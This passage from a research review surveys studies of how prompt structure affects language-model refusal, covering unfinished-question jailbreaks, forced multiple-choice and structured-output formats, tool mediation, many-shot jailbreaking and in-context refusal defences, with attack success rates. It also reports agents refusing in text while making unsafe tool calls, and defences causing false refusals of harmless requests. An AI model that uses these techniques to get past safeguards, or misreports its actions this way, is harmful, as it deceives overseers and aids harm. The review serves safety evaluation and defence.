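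A harmless question at the start reduced compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. If Jordan had compared the larger request only with this harmless-question control, the technique would have seemed to raise compliance on several models where it made no difference or lowered it.

The unrelated requests help separate the effect of an earlier refusal from the effect of the refused request being related to the next one. Opus 5 complied 16.8 percentage points more often after refusing an unrelated request than when asked directly, and a further 19.7 points more often when the refused request was a larger version of the same question. Haiku 4.5 complied 30.5 points less often after refusing an unrelated request, and using a related request recovered only 14.5 of those points. All nine models complied more often after a related request than after an unrelated one. They differ mainly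 in how the earlier refusal itself affects the next answer.

Jordan suggests that models tend to stay consistent with their previous reply. A model that has declined to present a ranking as fact can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but if it has declined to give instructions, giving a shorter version would contradict that refusal. The explanation is plausible, but it rests only on the models' behaviour, and none of their activations were available to test it.

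A second experiment supports the distinction. It used 399 pairs of a model and a prompt from public test sets that the model had refused on some tries but not others. No model complied significantly more often after a larger request, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often. Most refused requests in these sets asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan then tested versions of 265 such requests rewritten to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of them on all four tries, when about 29 would be expected if the rewriting had made no difference.

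The rewriting changed what the user was asking for, so it doesn't measure the effect of wording or layout. It does suggest that the content of these requests mattered much more than the earlier turn. The technique also looks unpromising as a jailbreak, since the increases occurred on opinion questions that OpenAI's guidelines say models should not refuse solely because of their topic.

Jordan's experiment adds an earlier turn but never swaps the order of two turns. Jordan cites an experiment by Meincke and colleagues that tested the reverse order, with a smaller request first, on the same version of GPT-5 mini. Adding a scripted turn in which the model had already complied with the smaller request raised the share of requests not refused from 32.7% to 65.8%. GPT-5 mini's change in Jordan's experiment was only 5.2 points and may be due to chance. However, the two experiments used different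 requests, and Meincke and colleagues scripted the model's earlier reply while Jordan let the model write it. A proper test of order would put the same two requests in both orders and score both replies.

### Complete and unfinished questions

A prompt that stops mid-sentence gives the model something to finish before it can naturally refuse. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, tested whether this makes refusal less likely. They wrote 210 harmful questions in one complete and several unfinished forms, and gave them to five chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and one base model.

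The overall attack success rate (ASR) was 26.4% for complete questions and 38.4% for unfinished ones. The researchers counted any harm score above 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 as a success, although their judge's instructions describe scores of up to 0.2 as harmless, so these rates are generous. If only scores above 0.5 count, the rates fall to 13.8% and 25.0%. The gap shrinks only from 12 points to 11, so it does not depend on the low threshold. With 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, the rates on Llama 3.1 8B were 59.0% for complete questions and 75.1% for unfinished ones.

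The judge exaggerated the difference in at least one comparison. For one kind of unfinished question on Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's labels gave success rates of 32.9% for complete questions and 63.3% for unfinished ones, whereas human labels gave 24.8% and 47.1%. The judge overstated success by 8 points for complete questions and 16 for unfinished ones, contrary to Kim and colleagues' argument that a judge's bias should affect both conditions equally. The human labels still show a difference of 22 points, so the effect is real for this model and this kind of ending.

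Whether the chat template is present matters as well, since a model without its markers may simply continue the user's sentence.

| Model | Chat template | ASR, complete questions | ASR, unfinished questions | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Absent | 32.9% | 57.9% | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present | 16.7% | 18.2% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Absent | 24.3% | 32.6% | 8.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | Present | 42.4% | 65.5% | 23.1 |

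The effect almost disappears when Llama is given its usual chat template. On Qwen, the template makes the effect larger and also makes the model less safe with complete questions. So the missing markers can't fully explain the effect, but results from a model without its chat template may be a poor guide to its behavior in an ordinary chat.

Kim and colleagues propose that models prioritize keeping a sentence coherent over refusing. A refusal would not fit as the continuation of an unfinished sentence, so the model completes the sentence first and refuses afterwards, if at all. Consistent with this, refusals appeared more often after the end of the sentence than before it. The explanation resembles the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

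In two models with 4 billion parameters, the team also doubled the activity of individual units whose activity correlated with sentence-ending punctuation. The models then refused immediately more often and gave fewer harmful answers. When the team quadrupled the activity instead, refusals fell again and the models produced irrelevant text. This is causal evidence that these units can affect refusal, but because the intervention disrupts the text so easily, it may do more than end sentences early.

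Leaving a question unfinished is not enough to increase harmful answers, since two of the nine kinds of added ending led to fewer harmful answers than the complete questions did. The added words also have meanings of their own, so the experiment changes wording along with layout. The unfinished form that only replaced the question mark with a comma comes closest to isolating the effect of the missing sentence ending.

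Training Llama 3.1 8B to refuse immediately, using 1,000 unfinished prompts of three kinds, did not solve the problem. The model improved clearly on only one of the three kinds, and on most kinds absent from the training data it improved little or got worse. The same training made Qwen3 4B give harmful answers more often, perhaps because that model usually reinterprets harmful requests safely and the training pushed it towards an unfamiliar style of refusal.

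It is unclear how far these findings apply to leading models. The team also tested the unfinished questions on GPT-4o, where the average harm score was between 0.02 and 0.04 for every ending, but gave no comparable scores for complete questions. The companies' own filters often cut short tests on other commercial models.

Writing the first words of the model's answer, as Wang and colleagues did with a base model, gives more control than leaving a question unfinished. Anyone who runs an open model can do this because they control the whole input. A company that runs its own model can block this without changing the model, by having its service reject answers that a user has already begun.

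## Do constraints on the form of the answer suppress refusal?

A prompt can influence how an answer begins by limiting its form, without supplying any of its words. A model given a forced choice can decline only by disobeying the instruction to pick an option. This hardly matters when the options are summaries of a news report, but when the request is harmful, it creates the kind of conflict that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives.

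Software can also enforce the form. According to *The Format Tax* (2026), programs now receive a model's answers by default as structured output, which has to fit a fixed set of fields and permitted values. *ExtractBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic enforce this by turning the required structure into a grammar and blocking every token that would break it.

Suppose a model would begin a refusal 95% of the time, and would otherwise answer A 3% of the time, B 1%, and C and D 0.5% each. If the software allows only the four letters, then

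P(A) = 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.005) = 60%

and the chance of a refusal is zero. In this invented example the model is as inclined to refuse as before, but the software discards the refusal. The main experiments on forced choice use instructions and block nothing, so the models in them could still have refused.

### Harmful requests as multiple-choice questions

For *When Choices Become Risks*, Chen and colleagues wrote 300 harmful how-to questions in Chinese and translated them into English. The questions cover five kinds of harm, including fraud, violence and invasion of privacy. Each has four plausible, harmful answers to choose from and no option to refuse. The team tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 on every question in seven formats, running one model both with and without reasoning.

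The team reports two attack success rates (ASR). The ordinary ASR counts responses that favour or justify a harmful option. The severe ASR is meant to count only responses with concrete detail that would help somebody carry out the harm. The table gives the average severe ASR for each format type.

| Type of format | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Options listed without an instruction | 8.0% | 10.0% |
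| Options announced as multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Choice requested | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Choice with reasons | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| Choice with reasons and a procedure | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| The same, with alternatives invited | 31.6% | 44.1% |

Individual models varied widely around these averages. When the Chinese prompts asked for a choice with reasons, the ordinary ASR was 1.7% for GPT-5, 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 4, 31.0% for GPT-4o, 82.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.0% for Qwen3-8B without reasoning. Turning on reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 86.7% in Chinese and made no real difference in English. Switching from Chinese to English raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 72.3% to 96.7% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.0% to 21.3%.

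Chen and colleagues say that even the models with the strongest refusals got worse. In Chinese, GPT-5's harmful answers rose from 1 to 5 out of 300, which could easily be chance. In English they rose from 2 to 13, which is very unlikely to be chance, though GPT-5 still gave far fewer harmful answers than most of the other models.

Asking for a procedure as well as reasons made many models safer again. In Chinese, Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 78.0% to 6.0%, and Qwen3-Max's from 65.7% to 20.3%. Perhaps a demand for a procedure looks more like the direct requests that models learn to refuse. But rates fell much less in English, and GPT-5-mini's rate in Chinese rose from 6.3% to 19.0%.

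The team also had three models write 300 Chinese questions each. Depending on which model wrote the questions, Claude Sonnet 4's ASR was 56.3% to 99.7% when it had to make a choice and give reasons, compared with 5.3% to 19.0% when it received them as open questions. The format clearly mattered here too, but it is less clear how harmful the answers were, because the generated questions may be closer to the border of what a model should answer and the team did not calculate a severe ASR for them.

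### Which part of the format matters?

Chen and colleagues caution that the seven formats also differ in instruction strength and in how much explanation they ask for. To separate some of these features, they ran smaller tests on the Chinese prompts that asked GPT-4o to choose an option and give reasons. Removing the options while still asking for an answer and an explanation cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 31.0% to 8.7%. Removing the request for reasons instead lowered it only to 30.0%.

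The second result is puzzling because GPT-4o was instructed to give only its choice, and the team's definition of success excludes a bare letter. Either GPT-4o often wrote more than it was asked to, or the judge counted some bare letters as successes.

The severe ASR has a similar problem. Its judge is instructed to count reasons supporting a harmful option as well as operational detail. Some of the 18-point rise between "choice requested" and "choice with reasons" may therefore come from the scoring, since the second prompt asks for reasons. People agreed with this judge on 92.7% of a sample of 300 responses, but the team does not report agreement for each format. The scoring can't explain the large increases that came before the prompts asked for reasons.

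In another test, the researchers kept the harmful questions but made the options harmless. Severe ASR for four models, which had ranged from 26.7% to 71.0%, fell to at most 2.0%, although the models still chose options. So the format does not make a model produce harmful material when the options contain none. This is limited evidence, because a model that picks a harmless option and explains it has little occasion to say anything harmful. The test also points to a limit of the main experiment, where the options already contain ideas for doing harm. A model that picks one and defends it may add less than a model that answers the open question without any options.

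The order of the options explains only part of the result. When the team shuffled the options, GPT-4o chose the same one again in 66.7% of the cases where it complied both times, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

### The instruction to reply with a letter

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) looked inside two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, for a cause of the suppressed refusals. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, so the options were not designed to trap a model into approving of harm.

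The researchers made the multiple-choice questions open-ended by removing the options, and reworded about 23% of the questions so that they still made sense. They asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times. Llama refused in about 10% of responses and Qwen in 1.3%. When the questions were multiple-choice and the prompt asked for only a letter, both models nearly always gave one, even for questions they usually refused in open-ended form. They were also about as likely to answer those questions correctly as the ones they never refused.

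The next experiment examined the parts of the prompt separately, using 154 questions that Llama refused in most runs when asked as open questions but answered correctly as multiple choice. As a signal of refusal, the researchers measured the probability that the reply would start with "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals of open questions and only 1.7% of its other answers.

The signal was about 0.5 when the prompt contained only the question and its options. Adding a sentence that announced a multiple-choice question left it between 0.34 and 0.52. An instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Moving this instruction between the system prompt and the user's turn made no measurable difference, and three phrasings of it gave similar results. Qwen also committed to a letter only when it received the instruction,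 though the test had just 40 questions.

The presence of the instruction mattered, but moving it had no effect. Placement did matter in the earlier experiment with rules for essays, but that experiment used 160 rules, and a model can follow one short instruction far more easily.

The two studies' results conflict on the effect of announcing a multiple-choice question. In Chen and colleagues' data, the announcement more than doubled the severe attack success rate (ASR). Both results may be right, because one experiment counts harmful answers to how-to questions and the other measures the first word of replies to factual questions.

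A drop in the probability that a reply opens with "I" is also ambiguous, because telling a model to reply with a letter makes every other opening less likely, including harmless ones. The researchers needed evidence from inside the models to show that the instruction interferes with refusal specifically.

### Reading the model layer by layer

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers before it produces a token. Epifantsev and colleagues used the tuned lens, a tool that estimates from each layer's activations which token the model will produce.

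With multiple-choice prompts, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen. The jump looked the same whether or not the model usually refused the open question, and the refusal signal stayed near zero in every layer. With open questions that the models tended to refuse, the signal grew gradually, from layer 11 to 25 in Llama and from layer 16 to 35 in Qwen. This suggests that the models choose a letter without starting to build up a refusal. The evidence is limited, though, because the researchers trained a separate lens for each format, and trained the multiple-choice one on prompts that almost never led to a refusal.

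They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely Llama's activations lined up with the refusal direction, which partly controls whether a model refuses. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Similarity to the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |
| WMDP questions it usually refuses, as multiple choice | 0.035 to 0.038 |
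| The same questions, open | 0.11 to 0.12 |
| Plainly harmful prompts | about 0.34 |

The open versions are about three times as close to the refusal direction as the multiple-choice versions, which are nearly level with harmless prompts. Both values are small, and the difference between them is only about a quarter of the distance between harmless and plainly harmful prompts. The two formats differed in their system prompts as well as in the options and the letter instruction. In Qwen, all the values were close to zero and few questions had led to a refusal, and the researchers call that result suggestive.

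Only the last test intervened in the process of choosing a letter. The researchers found the attention heads that contributed most to the letters and switched off the top ten in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal signal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05, a tenth of its level without the letter instruction. Switching off random heads in the same layers did almost nothing. In Qwen, the intervention did not restore refusal at all, and the paper lists the same failure for prompts whose system text demands a letter. The test therefore provides causal evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but only in one small model and under some prompts.

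### Adding an option to refuse

If a format suppresses refusal by leaving no room for it, the obvious remedy is to add an option to refuse. Chen and colleagues added one as a fifth option in the English prompts that asked for a choice with reasons.

| Model | ASR with four harmful options | ASR with a refusal option added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 1.3% |
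| Qwen3-Max | 66.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 64.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to nearly every question until declining became a valid answer, and then it declined. It could evidently detect that something was wrong with the questions. Llama 3.1 8B chose the new option only 2.0% of the time. It refused without choosing a listed option in another 33.3% of cases, hardly more often than before.

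A safety preamble, a short system prompt telling the model to put safety and ethics first, worked as well as the refusal option on GPT-4o, cutting the ASR from 34.3% to 1.3%. The paper gives no preamble results for other models. The refusal option has the advantage of changing what the model may answer without telling it to be more cautious. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change how readily a model refuses, so a preamble may also cause false refusals. But the paper that tested the two remedies doesn't report either one's effect on harmless questions, and a model could overuse a refusal option too.

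The team did check for false refusals when it fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 210 harmful multiple-choice questions paired with refusals and 210 harmless ones in the same format. On 60 new harmful questions in Chinese, the ASR fell from 65.0% to 0%, and the model refused none of 60 harmless ones. In an earlier attempt that used only harmful examples, the model had learned to refuse harmless multiple-choice questions too, much as the WildTeaming model learned to refuse anything inside a template. With only 60 test questions, the true ASR after training could be as high as about 5%.

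### What multiple-choice safety scores measure

Many safety benchmarks are multiple-choice because a program can score the answers without a judge. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how much the scores depend on this format. Gringras wrote multiple-choice and open versions of 220 questions from five benchmarks and gave them to five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered both versions of every question twice, once in a single call and once by combining answers from three calls, for a total of 4,400 responses.

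| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (resisting the user's opinion) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (avoiding social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

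On the three safety benchmarks, the same models looked 5 to 20 points safer when they answered freely than when they answered multiple-choice questions. On general knowledge, they did better with multiple choice. The format can also change which model ranks first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), while Opus 4.6 did best in open form (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

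The scoring method changed along with the format, so these differences can't be attributed to format alone. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a model judged the open ones, and a lenient judge would make open answers look safer. Gringras therefore attributes the gaps to the whole procedure rather than to a change in the models' underlying safety. The TruthfulQA result also comes from only 30 questions. None of the five benchmarks measures refusal, so the experiment supports a general point about safety scores but doesn't show that open questions lead to more refusals.

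Gringras cites two earlier findings that seem to conflict but can both be true. The SafetyBench benchmark found that models with better multiple-choice scores also tended to be safer when they wrote freely, while another paper found a large gap between the two formats. A correlation only requires models to rank in roughly the same order in both formats, so every model could still score much lower in one of them.

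A multiple-choice score can measure a model's knowledge, but not whether the model would refuse a person who simply asked. A model that answers most WMDP questions correctly has hazardous knowledge, which gives its developer good reason to worry about what would happen without safeguards. If a benchmark includes a safe option, the score can also show whether the model can identify that option when it is listed. Epifantsev and colleagues found no significant relation between answering a question correctly and refusing its open-ended version, so a developer who treats a WMDP score as a measure of refusal is misusing the benchmark.

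A high refusal rate on open questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is mostly used to fill in forms. In Chen and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the open English questions and 96.7% of the same questions in the format where it did worst. A forced-choice test is therefore the realistic one for a product that uses forced choice.

Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting results in both formats, as does Gringras. In a post about an earlier version of the study, *I used safety benchmarks to test agentic scaffolding*, Gringras wrote that none of the major model cards reviewed (developers' published descriptions of their models) identified the format used or included both scores.

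### Forms, tools and structured outputs

Software can change the format without anyone intending it. In the main part of Gringras' study, one program split each task into smaller questions, sent these to separate copies of the model and combined the replies. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options. Safety scores fell by 7.3 points on average, and restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models but none for Llama 4. This part of the study did measure refusal. With the program, GPT-5.2's false refusals fell from 57.1% to 37.1% on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, while Llama 4's refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 94.4% to 83.2%.

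Requiring a tool call also constrains the form of the answer, since the model has to produce a command in a fixed structure. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) presented the same harmful requests to eight open models. A system prompt that described the model as an agent had no consistent effect. Showing the model the relevant tools but telling it to answer in words lowered the refusal rate by an average of 23 percentage points. Telling it to call a tool brought the average total drop to 39 points, with a range from 15.5 for Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 for Llama-3.1-8B.

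More than half of the average fall therefore came before the model had to produce a tool call, so restricting the form of the answer can't fully explain it. The models' activations still contained clear information about harm, but a request had to be more harmful to trigger a refusal. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools mainly affect the step from recognising harm to refusing, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the two are separate.

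A model with tools can also refuse in writing while carrying out the request. *Before Retrieval Begins* found that 33.6% of the harmful tool calls in its tests came with a written refusal in the same turn. A judge that read only the text would have labelled these responses as refusals, so an evaluator has to check an agent's actions as well as its text. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), five open models made unsafe tool calls for 11% to 54% of the requests they had refused in chat.

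For forms and structured outputs, Chen and colleagues recommend including a valid way to decline, such as a value for "unsafe" or for passing the case to a person. A free-text field is a poor substitute, because the model may write a refusal there and the program will store it as an ordinary answer. Where every permitted answer is harmless, a forced choice may be what the developer wants. For example, a program that sorts abusive comments into categories needs a label for every comment, so a refusal would be a false refusal.

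A program can also let the model answer freely, then convert the answer to the required form in a second step. *The Format Tax* found that this recovers most of the accuracy open models lose when they must produce structured output. It should also help preserve refusals, if the final form has a value for them. Otherwise the second step must turn a refusal into one of the permitted answers.

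## What do examples in the prompt do to refusal?

A prompt can show the model what kind of answer to give instead of describing it. In the bus route prompt, the summary of the museum story shows how short and plain the next summary should be. Picking up a pattern from such an example is called in-context learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) defines it as learning from the information in the prompt alone, without further training.

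In-context learning can also affect refusal. Examples of an assistant answering harmful requests make another harmful answer a more plausible continuation, which works against safety training, while examples of refusals make another refusal more plausible.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat demonstrations as evidence about how the model should behave:

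log odds of a behaviour = log odds before the examples + evidence from the examples

Training sets the first term and the examples supply the second. When the odds start very low, the first examples barely change what the model does. Its behaviour then changes quickly as the odds approach even, and levels off after that. The team fitted this account to Llama 3.1 8B's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it agreed with psychopathic statements. The account's predictions for held-out data correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. This is only indirect evidence about refusal, because agreeing with a statement differs from answering a harmful request.

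### Anthropic's many-shot study

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found that the models it tested gave harmful answers when the prompt contained enough demonstrations of an assistant behaving badly. Five demonstrations had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 consistently produced harmful answers. On yes-or-no questions about malevolent traits, about 128 were enough for Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B to adopt the harmful answers. Prompts could hold hundreds of demonstrations because the amount of text a model could read at once had grown from about 4,000 tokens, typical at the start of 2023, to a million in some models a year later. Newer models have since replaced all five.

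The effect followed a power law. If n is the number of demonstrations, then on average

−log P(harmful response) = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the quantity falls, and K is its floor. The lower the quantity, the more likely a harmful response. Suppose that K is 0 and α is 0.5. Going from 4 to 64 demonstrations multiplies n by 16, which divides the quantity by 4, the square root of 16. With C set to 16, the invented figures are as follows:

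| Demonstrations | −log P | Probability of the harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1 | 36.8% |

An evaluator who stopped at 16 demonstrations might see no harmful responses and conclude that the model was safe, although the same law holds for any number of demonstrations. The table suits one-word answers. For longer answers, the formula gives the probability of one particular text, which stays tiny even when the model is very likely to give a harmful answer of some kind.

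Anil and colleagues found similar power laws for ordinary tasks, such as trivia questions. This is some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism as useful in-context learning. If so, removing the vulnerability could damage that learning. A shared mechanism would also explain why larger versions of Claude 2.0 needed fewer demonstrations, since larger models tend to learn faster from a prompt. Changing the format by relabeling the dialogue turns affected C but hardly affected α.

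Safety training also mostly raised C, even when the training data included many-shot prompts with harmless final answers. In the example above, doubling C raises the number of demonstrations needed for a probability of 13.5% from 64 to 256. Halving α instead would raise it to 4,096. Training therefore made the attack require more demonstrations but did not prevent it, and Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting solution must reduce α or raise K.

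They also tried changing the prompt before it reached the model. In a test with 205 demonstrations and requests involving deception, adding warnings before and after the prompt cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 61% to 2%. Putting refusal demonstrations at the front only cut it to 54%. They left the effect of the warnings on harmless requests to future work.

### Is it the examples or the length of the prompt?

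Adding examples also makes a prompt longer, so either the examples or the length could change how often a model refuses. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, using Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models and 50 clearly harmful requests. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different numbers of examples and found that the attack success rate (ASR) depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples.

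They then changed the content of the examples. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers led to at least as many harmful responses as harmful examples did, and meaningless text often had a similar effect. Learning from harmful demonstrations can't explain this. Meaningless text doesn't even show an assistant that always answers, as the harmless examples do.

However, these prompts began with an instruction that encouraged harmful answers. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Length may therefore weaken a model's resistance to an instruction that already encourages harmful answers, rather than cause them by itself. The attack success rate also rose, fell and rose again as prompts grew, which doesn't fit a single power law.

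The earlier explanation did fit the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Harmful examples made that model more likely to give harmful answers, but harmless ones did not. The chat version resisted harmful examples better but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaking, which may have taught the model to recognise runs of harmful examples without making it safer in long prompts generally. The comparison involves only one pair of models, and other differences in their training could also explain the results.

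Anil and colleagues found that the topics of the demonstrations mattered, while Kim, Lee and colleagues found that they made little difference. Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that the source of the examples may explain the disagreement, because they took theirs from public datasets and Anil and colleagues used newly generated ones.

The apparent effect of length may actually come from dilution, since harmless filler also makes the harmful request a smaller share of the prompt. *LongGuard* (2026) separated these effects in safety classifiers, which are models that flag unsafe text. When harmless text filled the prompt, the share of unsafe cases that the classifiers caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When repeated unsafe text filled the same space, the share fell by only about 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution. If chat models behave similarly, harmless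 examples would hide a harmful request better than harmful examples do, as the Llama results suggest. This remains an inference about refusal, though, because a classifier only has to flag the text.

Fu and colleagues found that some newer models handle long prompts better when the harmful request is explicit. The content of the filler can still matter. Hadeliya and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-nano completed the most harmful tasks after unrelated fiction, fewer after random tokens, and the fewest after a list of other tasks. Grok 4 Fast showed no such pattern. Both experiments used filler rather than harmful examples, so they don't show how newer models respond to hundreds of such examples.

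### Can training remove the effect?

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from training than Anil and colleagues did. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot prompts that ended in a refusal or a reply that stayed polite. They also tested input sanitisation, where a service removes role markers from the user's text so that an invented dialogue no longer looks like real turns. Half of the many-shot training prompts used substitute labels, as such prompts might after sanitisation.

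With the longest prompts tested, usually 48 demonstrations, the trained model gave almost no inappropriate answers. On three of the four test sets, adding demonstrations no longer made the bad response more likely, so training had changed the slope, which Anil and colleagues had failed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the substitute labels; the training did not generalise without them.

On the fourth test set, the harmful response still became more likely with each demonstration, but more slowly. Ackerman and Panickssery project that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens. They tested only up to about 8,000 tokens, so it is unknown whether the protection lasts at the projected length. Experiments by Kim, Lee and colleagues show that Llama 3.1 accepts prompts far longer than those they tested.

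The training had few side effects. False refusals fell, and the model learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as before, but two language models used as judges preferred the original model's replies in long ordinary conversations. This suggests that protection need not reduce in-context learning, at least for a small model and moderately long prompts.

### Where the demonstrations stand

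In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (EMNLP 2025), Cobbina and Zhou moved an identical block of five demonstrations between the start and end of the system prompt and the start and end of the user's message. They tested ten open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on eight ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and summarising news. Putting the block at the start of the prompt improved results by up to 6 points. Putting it at the end of the user's message changed more than 30% of predictions without making answers to questions more accurate.

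On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, average accuracy was between 68.7% and 69.5% in the three positions that place the demonstrations before the question, and 45.2% in the one that places them after it. The differences among the first three could be due to chance. When the demonstrations come after the question, the last thing the model reads is a demonstration, which may distract it from the question.

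No position for the examples was best for every model and task. Llama 3 70B generally did best with them at the start of the user's message, and the smallest Qwen model with them in the system prompt. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the paper in one place reports an 18-point gain on MMLU from examples at the start of the system prompt, and elsewhere gives figures that imply a 35-point gain.

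Cobbina and Zhou did not measure refusal, so applying their results to refusal is an inference. A model that overlooks a question when examples follow it might also overlook the harm in a request. Or it might answer badly, as some agents did when filler followed their task. The system prompt may matter more for refusal than for general knowledge because it has greater authority. A test would need to place the same refusal demonstrations in all four positions and count refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

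### Refusal demonstrations as a defence

Developers can add examples of refusals to a prompt without retraining the model, a method known as in-context defence. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on six small open models using XSTest. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Harmful requests accepted, no examples | With refusal examples | Harmless requests fully refused, no examples | With refusal examples |
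|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 13.0% | 6.8% | 11.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 35.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 31.5% | 26.0% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 15.0% | 15.6% | 8.0% | 6.4% |

Acceptance of harmful requests fell from 7.5% to 6.5% on the sixth model, Llama 3.1 8B. The examples helped DeepSeek and Phi, seemed to make Mistral less safe, and made little difference to the others. A change of one percentage point is two or three requests, so the smaller differences mean little. False refusals rose on four of the five models in the table. Full refusals on a separate set of ordinary user questions rose by 0.4 to 2.7 percentage points on Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen.

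These side effects are small compared with those of some other defences. One defence, which had the model inspect each request before answering, made Mistral refuse 80.8% of the harmless XSTest requests. But refusal examples can also affect tasks unrelated to safety. Llama's accuracy on a set of health questions fell from 53% to 36%, while Mistral's and Qwen's hardly changed.

In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests into six kinds of jailbreak prompt, whereas XSTest contains direct requests. They combined three refusal examples with one of two system prompts. The role prompt described the model as a safe assistant, and the task prompt defined its job as giving safe answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on requests from AdvBench.

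| Model | Role prompt | With refusal examples | Task prompt | With refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 5.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 7B | 5.4% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.5% | 2.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 9.2% | 22.4% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a role prompt and weaken a task prompt. The second claim has more support. Refusal examples made three models safer with the role prompt but made Qwen3 less safe, especially with reasoning on. Averaged over four test sets, adding either refusals or harmless examples lowered safety by 0.6 to 4.0 points with both prompts, but the results varied by more than that.

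The team suggests that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. It offers a mathematical argument for this explanation, but the safety rates alone can't confirm it. The team also tested only one wording of each type of prompt, so particular phrases might account for the difference. The largest drop in safety, 21.2 points on Qwen 7B, came from adding harmless examples to the task prompt, so refusals in the examples can't be the only cause.

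A real refusal earlier in a conversation can also act as a demonstration. Jordan cites a 2025 analysis by Singhania and colleagues, in which the ASR was 54.7% overall but 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. Those conversations may have begun with more obviously harmful requests, so the refusal may not have caused the difference. In Jordan's own controlled experiment, an earlier refusal made some models more likely to refuse and others less likely. Developers therefore can't assume that showing a model a refusal will make it refuse more often, and should test the examples with the model and system prompt their product will use.

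## Does layout matter more than wording?

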